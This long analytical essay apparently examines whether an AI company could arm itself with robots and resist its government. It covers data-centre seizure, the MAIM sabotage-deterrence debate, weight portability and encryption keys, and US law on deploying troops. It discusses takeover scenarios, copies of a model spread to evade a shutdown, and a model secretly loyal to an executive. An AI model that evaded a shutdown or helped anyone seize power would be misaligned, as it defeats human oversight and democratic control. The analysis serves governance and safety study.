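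Production is growing quickly on any of these counts. Morgan Stanley raised its 2026 forecast for shipments in China from 28,000 to 50,000 robots (Liao, 2026, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*). Another Chinese manufacturer, AGIBOT (2026), says it took about three years to make its first 5,000 robots and three months to make the next 5,000. One of the jobs it advertises is loading and unloading tablet computers at a testing station, which is very different from soldiering. If the industry body's figure of 97 per cent is right, only about 1,200 robots came from outside China in those six months, so an American AI company would have to import its robots or start production from almost nothing.

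Cotra thinks poor control software limits robots more than poor bodies do. If so, the number of robots matters less, because a single software update could make thousands of machines in warehouses and shops much more capable. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate, particularly the hands, and that robots break down too often. A force that needed new elbow motors every week would depend on a steady supply of parts, which an army could cut off.

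### Growing openly and converting late

The reply to Steckler is that a company could do nearly all of this in public. In one scenario by Davidson and colleagues, a company replaces its own staff with AI, raises trillions of dollars, and builds factories and general-purpose robots across the country. The chief executive orders the robots to make weapons only after the government tries to break up the company as a monopoly. The company would have good commercial reasons for everything it did before that order. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced workers paid $30 an hour.

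The law might not stop such growth in time. Davidson and colleagues note that American law allows a monopoly that has not behaved anti-competitively, and that antitrust cases often last for years. Meanwhile, the company could hide its size behind subsidiaries and lobby for delay. They also mention, without assessing its plausibility, that a company that kept growing faster than everyone else might buy most of the country's resources without having to fight.

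Their historical precedent is Britain, whose lead in the industrial revolution helped it conquer much of the world. British industry belonged to thousands of firms and needed workers to run its machines, whereas a few executives might control an automated industry.

Late conversion would be slower than the scenario implies. American industry had government money and full official support when it turned to war production in the 1940s, yet Ford's Willow Run bomber plant in Michigan, begun in spring 1941, did not reach its target of about one bomber an hour until 1944. General-purpose robots could switch faster, because they need new instructions instead of months of training, but the company would still have to change its tooling and find different supplies. A company that already made delivery drones would have the least to change. Even a few weeks might be too long, since the government would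 be in open conflict with the company and could cut off its electricity or send troops to the data centres that run its AI.

A company would probably need a larger force than a military faction would to seize power, unless the government hesitated because it depended on the company's AI. Some plotters have won with a small force while the rest of the army stood by. But the Ghanaian officers Singh studied held back partly because they did not want to shoot fellow soldiers, and few officers would feel that way about a company's machines.

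### The East India Company

Several companies have had their own armies, including the East India Company and, more recently, Russia's Wagner group. The home government eventually prevailed over each of them. The East India Company began in 1600 as a group of London merchants with a royal charter to trade in Asia. A 1661 charter allowed it to make war and peace with non-Christian rulers. In 1757, at Plassey in Bengal, about 3,000 of its soldiers defeated an army of about 50,000, largely because one opposing commander had secretly agreed to keep his troops out of the battle.

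Victory gave the Company tax revenue, which no ordinary merchant had. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces, and Indian taxpayers then paid for further conquests. By 1857 it had more than 200,000 Indian soldiers, known as sepoys, under British officers. It could outspend and outgun most of the states around it.

The Company never tried to do the same to Parliament. In 1773 it was nearly bankrupt and needed a £1.4 million government loan, which gave Parliament the chance to pass a law regulating how the Company governed. From 1784 a board of ministers supervised its civil and military affairs. Parliament ended its monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and its remaining trade 20 years later. The Company's friends and shareholders in Parliament resisted some of these measures, but its charter needed renewing every 20 years, its directors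 lived in London, its ships depended on the Royal Navy, and its officers expected to return home to enjoy the money they had made.

The sepoys served for pay, status and their regiments, and had little reason to care about the Company itself. In May 1857 soldiers of its Bengal Army mutinied, and most of that army's regular Indian regiments followed or had to give up their weapons. The Madras Army stayed almost entirely loyal. The Company survived only with the help of Crown regiments and Indian allies, and in 1858 Parliament transferred its territory and armies to the Crown. Some of the Company's European soldiers objected to being transferred without their consent, and about 10,000 took their discharge.

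Parliament therefore prevailed over the Company through money and law, and the takeover came 85 years after the first major regulation. The Indian states that had faced the Company's army had no such influence over the Company. The nearest equivalent to those states today may be a country that relies on a foreign AI developer and has no power over the developer's charter, directors or chips.

### Wagner's march on Moscow

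Wagner was a Russian private military company run by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin. American officials estimated in January 2023 that it had 50,000 fighters in Ukraine, about four fifths of them convicts it had recruited with the promise of a pardon. Russian law prohibited mercenary work and did not recognise private military companies, so Wagner existed only because the Kremlin tolerated it. It also depended on the state for money and ammunition. President Vladimir Putin later said that the government had paid about 86 billion roubles (roughly a billion dollars) for Wagner's wages and bonuses in one year.

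In June 2023 the defence ministry ordered all such groups to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended Prigozhin's independence. He refused. On 24 June his men occupied the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don almost without a fight, and a column drove north towards Moscow. Prigozhin claimed to have 25,000 men, though British intelligence reportedly put the number closer to 8,000. His forces shot down several aircraft and killed more than a dozen airmen. That evening, after Belarus's president negotiated a deal, Prigozhin turned the column around at what he said was 200 kilometres from the capital.

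Wagner's fighters were loyal to their commanders and to generous pay, but many also considered themselves patriots, and Prigozhin insisted that he was marching against the defence minister, not Putin. No prominent general joined him. Few units tried to stop him either, as one would expect if officers were waiting to see who would win. Putin called the revolt treason on television that morning, and Prigozhin had no equally strong reply. He could probably have reached Moscow's outskirts, but without a secure supply of ammunition he would have faced a much larger army.

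The state prevailed by bargaining as well as strength. It dropped the criminal charges and offered the fighters army contracts, a move to Belarus or a return home. Prigozhin died in a plane crash two months later. The march is weak evidence that a government can reliably defeat a private army at home, because nobody knows what would have happened if Prigozhin had kept going.

### How an AI company would differ

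Both governments could pressure or win over the people in the private force. Parliament controlled the careers and property of the Company's British officers, and the Kremlin could offer Wagner's men a different employer. A government couldn't influence robots this way, because they have no families to return to and can't accept pardons. If an AI company's factories made their own parts and ammunition, the government would also lose the control over supplies that limited Prigozhin.

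Delay would also help the company. Parliament could regulate the East India Company in stages because the Company's army was months away by sea and had no plans to seize London. Binder observes that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. If a government took eight years over an antitrust case, the company might be far more powerful by the time it ended.

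In other respects an AI company is much weaker than either of these predecessors, which already had experienced soldiers and whose governments had encouraged them to fight. An AI developer in 2026 has office workers and data centres. It would have to create its force inside the country whose government it meant to resist, while relying on that government's courts to protect its property and on the public grid for much of its electricity. The engineers who might build such a force are also still human, and any of them could go to the police.

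Both governments kept the forces they took over. The Crown inherited an army with which it ruled India for another 90 years, and Russia's defence ministry collected more than 2,000 pieces of Wagner's heavy equipment. The men had some choice, since thousands of the Company's European soldiers went home and Wagner's fighters could refuse a contract. But a president who defeated an armed AI company could gain an army of captured robots that had no way of refusing him.

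## What troops could capture at a data centre

A government could send troops to an AI company's data centres before the company has built robots. What the troops would have to control depends on whether the government wants to disable, occupy or operate a data centre. Disabling it means stopping its computers, while occupying it means holding the site and keeping the company out. Operating it means running the AI for the government's own use, which is much harder, but a president who wants to escape the courts would find it much more tempting.

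| Aim | What the captor must control | What troops can take by force | What may stay out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable | Power, cooling or network links | Any of these, at a known site | Copies of the AI running elsewhere |
| Occupy | The buildings and chips, with enough power and cooling to keep the chips usable | The buildings and chips | A steady supply of power, water and spare parts |
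| Operate | All of the above, plus the weights, the access keys and skilled staff | The buildings, the chips and any unprotected weights stored there | Keys held elsewhere, and people's willingness to work |

Disabling a data centre is the simplest aim, because the computers need constant electricity and cooling. Cutting the network links does less, because it keeps the AI from serving anyone outside but lets the computers inside go on running. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutting down an AI system as fairly straightforward if it exists only in data centres, but much harder, and perhaps impossible, once it has spread to personal computers and other scattered machines. The paper's examples are an AI that has escaped human control and one that a criminal is using for a cyberattack, but a company that feared a raid could also spread copies.

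An occupying force wants the equipment to keep working, so it has to maintain the site as well as guard it. Guarding is probably the easier job. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which covers how countries could check each other's compliance with a treaty, says that chip theft is much easier to prevent than the theft of model weights. It suggests that existing fences and cameras may be enough to protect the chips if both sides can monitor them. Troops who hold a site can also count the chips, which would tell the government how much compute the company had there, but they would need the company's records to find out how it had been used.

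### Portable weights and immovable power supplies

Suppose that a model has 1.05 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, and stores each one in two bytes:

1.05 × 10¹² × 2 bytes = 2.1 × 10¹² bytes, or 2.1 terabytes.

A pocket-sized drive can hold this. A 10-gigabit-per-second network link, which is modest for a data centre, could send it abroad in 28 minutes.

The data centre itself is much harder to move or hide. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the largest, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026. It had overtaken Colossus 2 in Tennessee, at about 946 megawatts. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The data centre figures are estimates of how much power the computers could draw, which may be more than they use at a given moment.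 About one in five such estimates is wrong by more than a factor of 1.4, but both sites would be conspicuous even with an error of that size.

Running one copy of the model takes very little of this hardware. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* describes a model of national AI power by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory, in which a standard cabinet holds 32 processors. If each has 80 gigabytes of memory, as an H100 does, the cabinet has 2.56 terabytes, enough to hold the weights with some room to spare. The same researchers put New Carlisle's capacity at the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors, which would fill roughly 14,700 cabinets. A company that lost New Carlisle could still run its best model in one cabinet elsewhere, though only for a limited number of users.

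How much a raid achieves depends on what the company needs its AI for. Losing the large data centres would defeat a plan that relies on millions of AI workers to design weapons and run factories, and would stop most attempts to train a better model. But the company's plan might survive if it relies only on exclusive access to one brilliant AI strategist or hacker. Even troops who arrived quickly could not be sure of preventing this, because companies routinely make backups and nobody can prove that no other copy exists.

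The weights are harder for outsiders to obtain than their small size suggests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a model's weights as of December 2025, although it warned that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. The company's own executives, however, can simply order a copy of the weights.

### Keys and people

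Troops who find the weights may not be able to use them. A developer can encrypt the weights and keep the digital key in another building or another country. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a draft standard for the highest of five levels of protection, intended to withstand even the most capable states. It treats physical security as the basis for all other protections, and it borrows from the rules for rooms where American intelligence agencies handle secrets, which cover walls, alarms, access, soundproofing and stray electronic signals. Although such a building would delay a spy, an army could eventually get through the walls. It would still be unable to use encrypted weights if the key were elsewhere.

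*AI Security Priorities* (2026) discusses hardware that would enforce custody of the weights, partly so that governments could use AI in highly sensitive national security work. If it worked against foreign spies, it would probably also work against the developer's own government, unless that government already held a key. An army that buys AI has good reasons to ask for a key, because it could then keep its systems running if the supplier went bankrupt or turned hostile. But the same key would let a president who had turned against the constitution operate a captured model within hours, so the success of a raid might depend on whether a contract signed years earlier had given the government a key.

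Soldiers can bring staff back to their desks, but they can't easily tell whether an engineer is doing his best. Staff who maintain the pumps, transformers and cabinets would be easier to replace, since other data centres employ people with the same skills. Few people know how to run the model across thousands of chips or train the next one. When President Ronald Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers in August 1981, supervisors, non-striking controllers and military controllers kept a reduced flight schedule going. That was possible because the military already had its own air traffic controllers, but it has hardly anyone who has trained a frontier model.

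If the company's staff refused to help, a government could still recruit from rival developers, offer the staff more pay, appeal to their patriotism or threaten them with prison. It might also use the captured AI to explain the company's software, since these models already write a great deal of it. The staff's refusal would probably delay a determined government by weeks or months, which could matter during a coup but would make little difference to a dictatorship that lasted for years.

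Troops who seize a data centre can deny the developer the chips there for as long as they stay. They can also cut off most of the developer's income and stop any project that needs those chips. However, they may not obtain a working model, and if they do, it may not be the only one. They also cannot rule out that the model is secretly loyal to the former chief executive.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

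On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began an offensive against Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. Another drone came close enough to a third AWS data centre, in Bahrain, to damage it. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud providers.

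AWS divides each region into availability zones, clusters of data centres that are supposed to fail separately so that customers can survive the loss of one. Iran's strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE. They damaged buildings and power supplies, and the water used to put out the fires caused more damage. Banking, payment, ride-sharing and food delivery services failed, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE, threatened data centers*.

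Recovery has been slow. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported on 3 March that AWS expected prolonged disruption. Services in Bahrain failed a second time that month, and damage to another zone in April took the whole region offline. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore Bahrain or one of its three UAE zones. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reported that customers had permanently lost any data stored only in those places. Work on the other two UAE zones was continuing.

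Most customers kept their services running elsewhere. The National's *Amazon Web Services unable to restore Bahrain data network knocked out* (2026) reports that they restored backups in other regions or copied whatever data they could still reach. After the first strike, AWS advised customers in Bahrain to move, and most did so in the weeks before the second zone failed, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

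The arithmetic suggests that an AI developer in the same position would lose its chips and keep any model it had stored elsewhere. But the customers in the Gulf had Amazon's help and nobody was pursuing them, whereas a developer whose own government had just raided it might find that no cloud company would take its business. Moving a bank's records to another region is also far easier than moving a job that occupies 471,000 processors, because very few sites in the world are that large.

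The strikes are poor evidence of whether troops could occupy or operate a site, since Iran wanted to do neither. Drones and fire hoses destroy equipment that a captor would want to use. Domestic troops could shut down the computers without damaging them and restart them later.

### Foreign sites, landlords and the state's own reliance

A large developer has data centres in several places, often in several countries. Suppose it spreads its compute evenly over ten sites, four of them abroad. If troops shut down all six sites at home, the developer would still have 40 per cent of its compute and an undamaged model. The government could ask its allies to close the other four, which might take days or weeks. A less friendly host might refuse, or might seize the site and acquire an AI it could not have built.

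Many developers also rent data centres. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1, an earlier site in Tennessee, and Anthropic as its user. Troops who occupied it to stop Anthropic would be seizing a competitor's property, and might find other customers' work in the same buildings. The owner of a site can also cut off a developer's access, and ordering it to do so would often be quicker and quieter than a raid. A president on good terms with the owner might not need to issue an order.

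The government may also be one of the data centre's customers. The American military runs the unclassified version of Claude on AWS, and it did not disclose whether the Iranian strikes had affected its work. An army that raided its supplier could disrupt its own planning, unless someone had checked beforehand that the copy of the model on its network could run independently.

A company might retaliate, or threaten to, with whatever AI it still had running. A cyberattack needs much less compute than an industrial programme. No developer is known to have done anything like this. Executives who tried it would turn a dispute in which courts and the public might support them into a plain crime, and many of their staff would probably refuse to help. The threat is more serious if one company's AI is far ahead of the tools defending the country's networks.

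Troops would also benefit from the sites' locations being public. Epoch AI finds them through satellite images, building permits and company announcements. This works in China too, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes an estimate that a Huawei site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Sites of less than 100 megawatts are harder to find and can together hold substantial capacity, so a patient company could hide some of its compute but not most of it.

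Large data centres also depend on a grid connection, or on a gas pipeline if they generate their own power, and their backup generators need fuel deliveries. The government regulates all of these suppliers and can talk to them before sending troops in.

Some future data centres may be built on military land. In October 2025 the US Air Force invited companies to lease ground on five of its bases for AI data centres. The bases offer empty land and good security, but the base commander would control the road, the gate and perhaps the power line. Troops would not have to drive through a city, and no crowd could gather outside. Such a site would be even more isolated than the election commission that South Korean soldiers entered readily.

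### Deterrence by sabotage

If the government could credibly threaten to disable a data centre, it might never have to do so. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states can deter each other in this way. They expect that a state would sabotage a rival's project rather than let the rival gain sole control of superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. A threatened state would start with spying and covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run. It could then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. Since every state would expect this, none would try to race ahead.

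Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat for companies to put them underground easily. They propose fully automated AI research as one activity that should provoke sabotage, because they expect it to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act.

Critics doubt that rivals would notice a dangerous advance in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 because it owed more to better algorithms than to more chips. A state that counted only chips and buildings could miss such an advance, or attack over a harmless one. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in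 California, adds that research becomes automated gradually, so no single step clearly justifies an attack. It also argues that the proposal is circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to win inspections but need inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

They also doubt that sabotage would work for long. Developers can restore the last good version of a model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached, according to MIRI. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that a country can rebuild a data centre or move its training to another, and they doubt that China would risk nuclear war by firing missiles at American data centres. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United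 States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and that two powers watching each other for an ill-defined danger could easily start a war by mistake.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this danger comes from the race for superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They also reject the demand for exact red lines, since the United States has deterred attacks on its power grid without saying precisely what would bring a nuclear response. This is a fair reply about red lines, but it is less convincing about delay. They defend MAIM as useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence, and a state that expects to rule the world may accept a delay of some months.

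Better defences could also reduce stability. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became resistant to hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missiles would remain. Mazarr nevertheless favours hardening, hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure so that neither side would gain much by striking first. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller also argue for a more resilient AI industry. Experience has led the UAE to consider dispersed, underground and blast-resistant buildings for a major AI project. These measures make sense against a foreign enemy, but hidden, hardened and dispersed sites that can survive Chinese missiles will also be difficult for the developer's own government to shut down.

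### The same threat against a company at home

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote about rival states, but their argument is stronger in some ways when a government acts against a company on its own soil. The government does not need missiles or have to fear nuclear retaliation. It can require reports and send inspectors, so it should see far more than a foreign spy would. It can also stop the company from rebuilding by keeping troops at the site, freezing the company's bank accounts and arresting its directors. The objection that sabotage only delays a project is therefore much weaker, except for work that the company can continue abroad.

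Red lines remain a problem because an AI company takes over more of the economy and the state one contract at a time, and officials who use its products every day may never find the right moment to object. A government also has more to lose by disabling its own leading developer than by disabling a rival's. It would lose a supplier, a great deal of tax revenue and perhaps its lead over other countries. A chief executive who knows this may not believe the threat. The threat becomes less credible as the state grows more dependent on the company, so it is weakest against a controlling developer, the kind of company the state would most need to restrain.

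The greatest difference is that the threat runs mostly in one direction. Under MAIM, each state can sabotage the other, so neither can use the threat to rule the other. A company could withdraw its service or attack the government's networks, but doing either openly would invite the raid it wants to avoid. Deterrence does not limit what the government can demand in return for leaving the power on. A president could demand safety inspections, but he could also demand a model that obeys him personally, and executives with soldiers outside might comply even if the order was unlawful.

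If troops only disabled the data centre, at least nobody would have the AI, including the president who gave the order. But troops who can reach the power supply can also reach the chips, and executives threatened with a shutdown may prefer to hand over access to the AI and keep their company.

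## Whether a government may lawfully send troops against an AI company

In the United States, whether the government may lawfully send troops against an AI company depends mostly on Congress. The president commands the army but generally needs an act of Congress to use it to take over a domestic business, and the laws now in force apply poorly to an AI company unless it has resorted to violence. Officers who are unsure whether to obey may listen to judges and military lawyers, even though a judge cannot physically stop troops.

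### The president's command of the army

The Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief and gives Congress the power to declare war, raise the army and make rules for it. According to Brooks (2025), in *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy*, the framers divided this authority because they considered the army the main threat to the young republic. Congress also decides when the president may call the state militias, today's National Guard, into federal service. A president can therefore choose the general who leads an operation on American soil, but still needs a legal basis for it.

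The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce the law unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly allows it. The penalty is up to two years in prison, but federal prosecutors, who work for the president, have almost never brought a case. The act doesn't cover National Guard troops under a governor's command, so a governor could send them to a data centre without violating the act.

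Courts could still review a governor's decision to send troops against a company. In August 1931 Governor Ross Sterling of Texas declared martial law and sent the National Guard to shut down the East Texas oil field, where overproduction had caused prices to collapse. He later used the troops to limit how much each well could produce. Some of the owners sued, and a federal court found that there had been no insurrection. In 1932 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Sterling, holding that judges may decide whether a military commander has exceeded his powers. This is probably the closest American precedent for using soldiers to control how much a lawful business produces.

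The main exception to the Posse Comitatus Act is the Insurrection Act, a group of laws that Congress passed between 1792 and 1871. The president can send troops if a state asks for help against an insurrection. He can also send them without a request if he believes that rebellion or "unlawful obstructions" have made it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts, or if violence or a conspiracy obstructs federal law. He must publicly order the insurgents to disperse. President Dwight Eisenhower used these powers in 1957 to send paratroopers to Little Rock, Arkansas, where the governor was resisting school desegregation. The Act's wording is broad, and in 1827 the Supreme Court held that the president alone decides whether such an emergency exists. Modern judges might still intervene if he plainly acted in bad faith.

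### Rulings on the National Guard in Los Angeles and Chicago

Presidents can also use section 12406 of the federal code on the armed forces, though recent rulings have narrowed it. The section allows the president to take command of National Guard troops if there is an invasion, a rebellion or a danger of rebellion, or if he is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws".

In June 2025 President Donald Trump took command of 4,000 members of the California National Guard after protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles. District Judge Charles Breyer ordered him to return them to the governor, but three appeal judges let the deployment continue, reasoning that courts owe the president great deference. In September Breyer also found that troops in Los Angeles had violated the Posse Comitatus Act, for instance by setting up traffic blockades, but the appeals court put that ruling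 on hold. Another panel then showed similar deference in a case about Portland, Oregon. That panel relied partly on data that the Justice Department later admitted were false, according to the Los Angeles Times' *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard* (2026).

The Supreme Court changed the law in *Trump v. Illinois* (2025), when six of the nine justices refused to let Trump deploy 300 members of the Illinois National Guard, as well as troops from Texas, to protect immigration officers and federal buildings in Chicago. The Court concluded that "regular forces" probably means the army and the other regular services, not civilian officers, as the government had argued. Before taking command of the Guard on this ground, a president must therefore have legal authority to enforce the law with regular troops and be unable to do it with them. He seldom has that authority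 because of the Posse Comitatus Act.

The government also claimed that the president has an inherent power to use troops to protect federal staff and property. It had long maintained that such protection does not violate the Posse Comitatus Act because it does not count as executing the laws. The majority replied that, if so, it was hard to see how protection could count as executing the laws under section 12406.

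Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that Illinois had given up the argument on which it won. Marty Lederman, a Georgetown law professor, had raised the argument in a brief, and the justices then asked both sides to address it. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the result on narrower grounds. He worried that the president could no longer send the Guard under this section if, for example, a mob were about to storm a federal courthouse in Philadelphia before the army could get there. He also pointed out that the majority had left alone both the Insurrection Act and the claimed power of protection, so presidents might use regular troops more often.

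On 23 October 2026 the appeal judges in the Los Angeles case ruled against Trump by two votes to one. RedState's *9th Circuit Deals Trump Major National Guard Defeat* (2026) reports that the majority did not consider sporadic attacks during the protests an organised uprising against the federal government. The majority also refused to let the administration drop its appeal, because it could then have avoided a binding precedent and made the same arguments again. The dissenting judge thought they should have allowed the withdrawal. Somin (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, considers the ruling important because judges reviewed a president's use of emergency powers instead of taking his word for it.

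OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in California, where the October ruling binds later appeal panels and the lower federal courts. It does not bind the courts responsible for the large data centres in Indiana and Tennessee. Neither ruling settles what the president could do under his claimed power of protection. Government agencies run software in commercial data centres, so he might send regular troops to one and say that they were protecting a federal function. A court would probably recognise that guarding a data centre is very different from removing its staff and taking over its computers, but the troops would already be there by the time it ruled.

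### What the Defense Production Act allows

Instead of sending troops, a president might order the company to work for the army. The Defense Production Act of 1950, which the Pentagon threatened to use against Anthropic in 2026, gives him some power to do this. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that under Title I he can make companies accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work. He must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise get enough of it without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Title III covers loans, purchases and subsidies for new production. Title VII includes voluntary agreements with industry, which Trump authorised for munitions makers in 2026.

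None of these titles allows the government to occupy a building. Title II of the original act gave the government power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. A company that wilfully refuses a Title I order risks a fine of up to $10,000, and its managers risk up to a year in prison, but prosecutors would have to prove the case in court.

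It is less clear whether the government could use Title I to obtain a model without its usual restrictions. Commerce Department rules let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not accept the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the order is for an item the supplier does not supply. An AI company could argue that its limits on use are part of those terms, and that a model retrained to ignore them would be a different product. The government could answer that it is asking for the same software with a few settings changed. The company's argument looks stronger if removing the limits would require months of new training.

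Most of the act is due to expire on 11 December 2026. Congress had moved the date from 30 September in a stopgap spending law but had not passed another extension by 30 November, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026). The act also lapsed for several weeks in late 2025. In April 2026, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend it for five years and limit Title I to declared emergencies and disasters. Since the president can declare a national emergency himself, the limit would mostly force him to act in public.

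Two less familiar statutes come closer to permitting a seizure. Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, which is still in force, lets the president order articles or materials that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces. If the manufacturer refuses, the president can take over the plant and run it. Congress had factories and mines in mind, and no court has decided whether access to an AI model is an "article". The Communications Act of 1934 lets a president who has proclaimed a war or a threat of war close or take control of wire communication facilities, provided that the government compensates the owners. A government lawyer might claim that a data centre is such a facility, although data centres mostly do computation rather than communication.

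### Soldiers at Montgomery Ward

Disputes over the wording of a seizure law can outlast the seizure, as they did when the US government seized Montgomery Ward during the Second World War. The company sold clothes, furniture and farm equipment through shops and by mail order. In early 1944 the War Labor Board, which settled wartime disputes between employers and unions, told the company to extend the expired union contract at its Chicago headquarters until workers could vote on whether to keep the union. The chairman, Sewell Avery, refused, and workers went on strike on 12 April.

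On 25 April, President Franklin Roosevelt ordered the Commerce Department to take over the Chicago operation, relying on the War Labor Disputes Act of 1943 and his powers as commander-in-chief. Officials arrived with the order the next day, but Avery refused to hand over control, even after soldiers came. He went home that evening and returned to his desk in the morning. Attorney General Francis Biddle, who had flown in from Washington, then told the soldiers to remove him, and two of them carried him out to the street. Newspapers across the country ran a photograph of the chairman in the soldiers' arms.

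The union won its election, and the government returned the property on 9 May, before a judge had ruled on the seizure. But Avery continued to defy the board, and in December Roosevelt ordered the army to take over Montgomery Ward properties in seven cities. In January 1945 a federal judge in Chicago ruled that the second seizure was illegal because the act covered businesses that made or mined things, while Montgomery Ward sold them. He still let the army stay during the appeal. In June the appeals court reversed his decision by two votes to one, reading "production" broadly enough to include distribution. The army gave the property back that October, after the war had ended, and the Supreme Court closed the case without deciding who was right.

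Soldiers had held the company's property for almost ten months under an order whose legality nobody ever settled. A judge today could read "article" or "wire communication" as broadly as the appeals court read "production", especially during a war.

### The steel mills and Jackson's three categories

The Supreme Court did rule on the next major seizure. In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike because the steel companies would not grant a pay rise without raising prices. On 8 April, President Harry Truman announced that his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, would take over most of the country's steel mills to keep them running. Truman sent no troops, and Sawyer told the company presidents to continue managing the mills on the government's behalf.

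Lawyers for two of the companies went to a judge's house that night. Another judge heard them the next morning and refused to intervene, but on 29 April Judge David Pine ruled that the seizure was illegal. An appeals court suspended his order the following day. The Supreme Court heard the case on 12 and 13 May and ruled against Truman on 2 June by six votes to three. He returned the mills that day, and the workers began a strike that lasted more than seven weeks.

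Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that President Truman needed authority from either Congress or the Constitution, and had neither. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize businesses during strikes and decided against it. Section 18 of the Selective Service Act and the requisition title of the Defense Production Act were available in 1952, but the government admitted that Truman had not met their conditions. Black also rejected the claim that a commander-in-chief could take private property at home to keep labour disputes from stopping production.

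Judges now rely more on the separate opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who argued that a president's power varies with what Congress has done. The president's position is strongest when Congress has authorised an action, because he then has his own constitutional powers and everything Congress can delegate to him. When Congress has said nothing, he is in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where he has only his own powers and the outcome may depend on the pressure of events. His position is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress, because a court can then support him only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot limit. Jackson put the steel seizure in this last category.

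As Roosevelt's attorney general in June 1941, Jackson had defended the use of about 2,500 soldiers to take over a strike-bound aircraft factory in California, two years before Congress passed the War Labor Disputes Act. In 1952 he distinguished that case from the one before him, partly because the aircraft company was working directly for the government. He also warned that presidents who had emergency powers would be more inclined to find emergencies. His warning is persuasive because he had defended the use of such powers himself, though critics could say that his change of mind suited his new job.

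### An order to occupy a data centre

Suppose the president orders an infantry battalion to occupy an AI company's largest data centre, remove the staff and hold the building until further notice. Whether the order is lawful depends on what Congress and the company have done beforehand.

If Congress has passed an act that lets the armed forces seize AI facilities dangerous to national security, the president is in the strongest of Jackson's categories. The company could still demand compensation, which the Fifth Amendment guarantees when the government takes private property for public use. It could also argue that its data centre is not dangerous in the sense of the act, much as Montgomery Ward argued that it did not produce anything. If the act allowed a seizure without mentioning soldiers, the use of troops would be open to challenge under the Posse Comitatus Act. Permission to stop the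 computers would not necessarily include permission to run the company's AI, so a president who started using the captured model might no longer be in the strongest category.

If Congress has said nothing about AI facilities, the president might claim to be in the zone of twilight, but a court would probably put him in the weakest position. Congress has legislated on seizure for more than a century. It let the general requisition power expire in 1953 and kept only narrow ones, which suggests that it does not want presidents to seize whatever they consider necessary. The Posse Comitatus Act would also count against him. His best argument would be urgency. A judge might tolerate a brief shutdown if the president had solid evidence that the company was hours from releasing something catastrophic, but urgency would be a weak argument for a months-long occupation.

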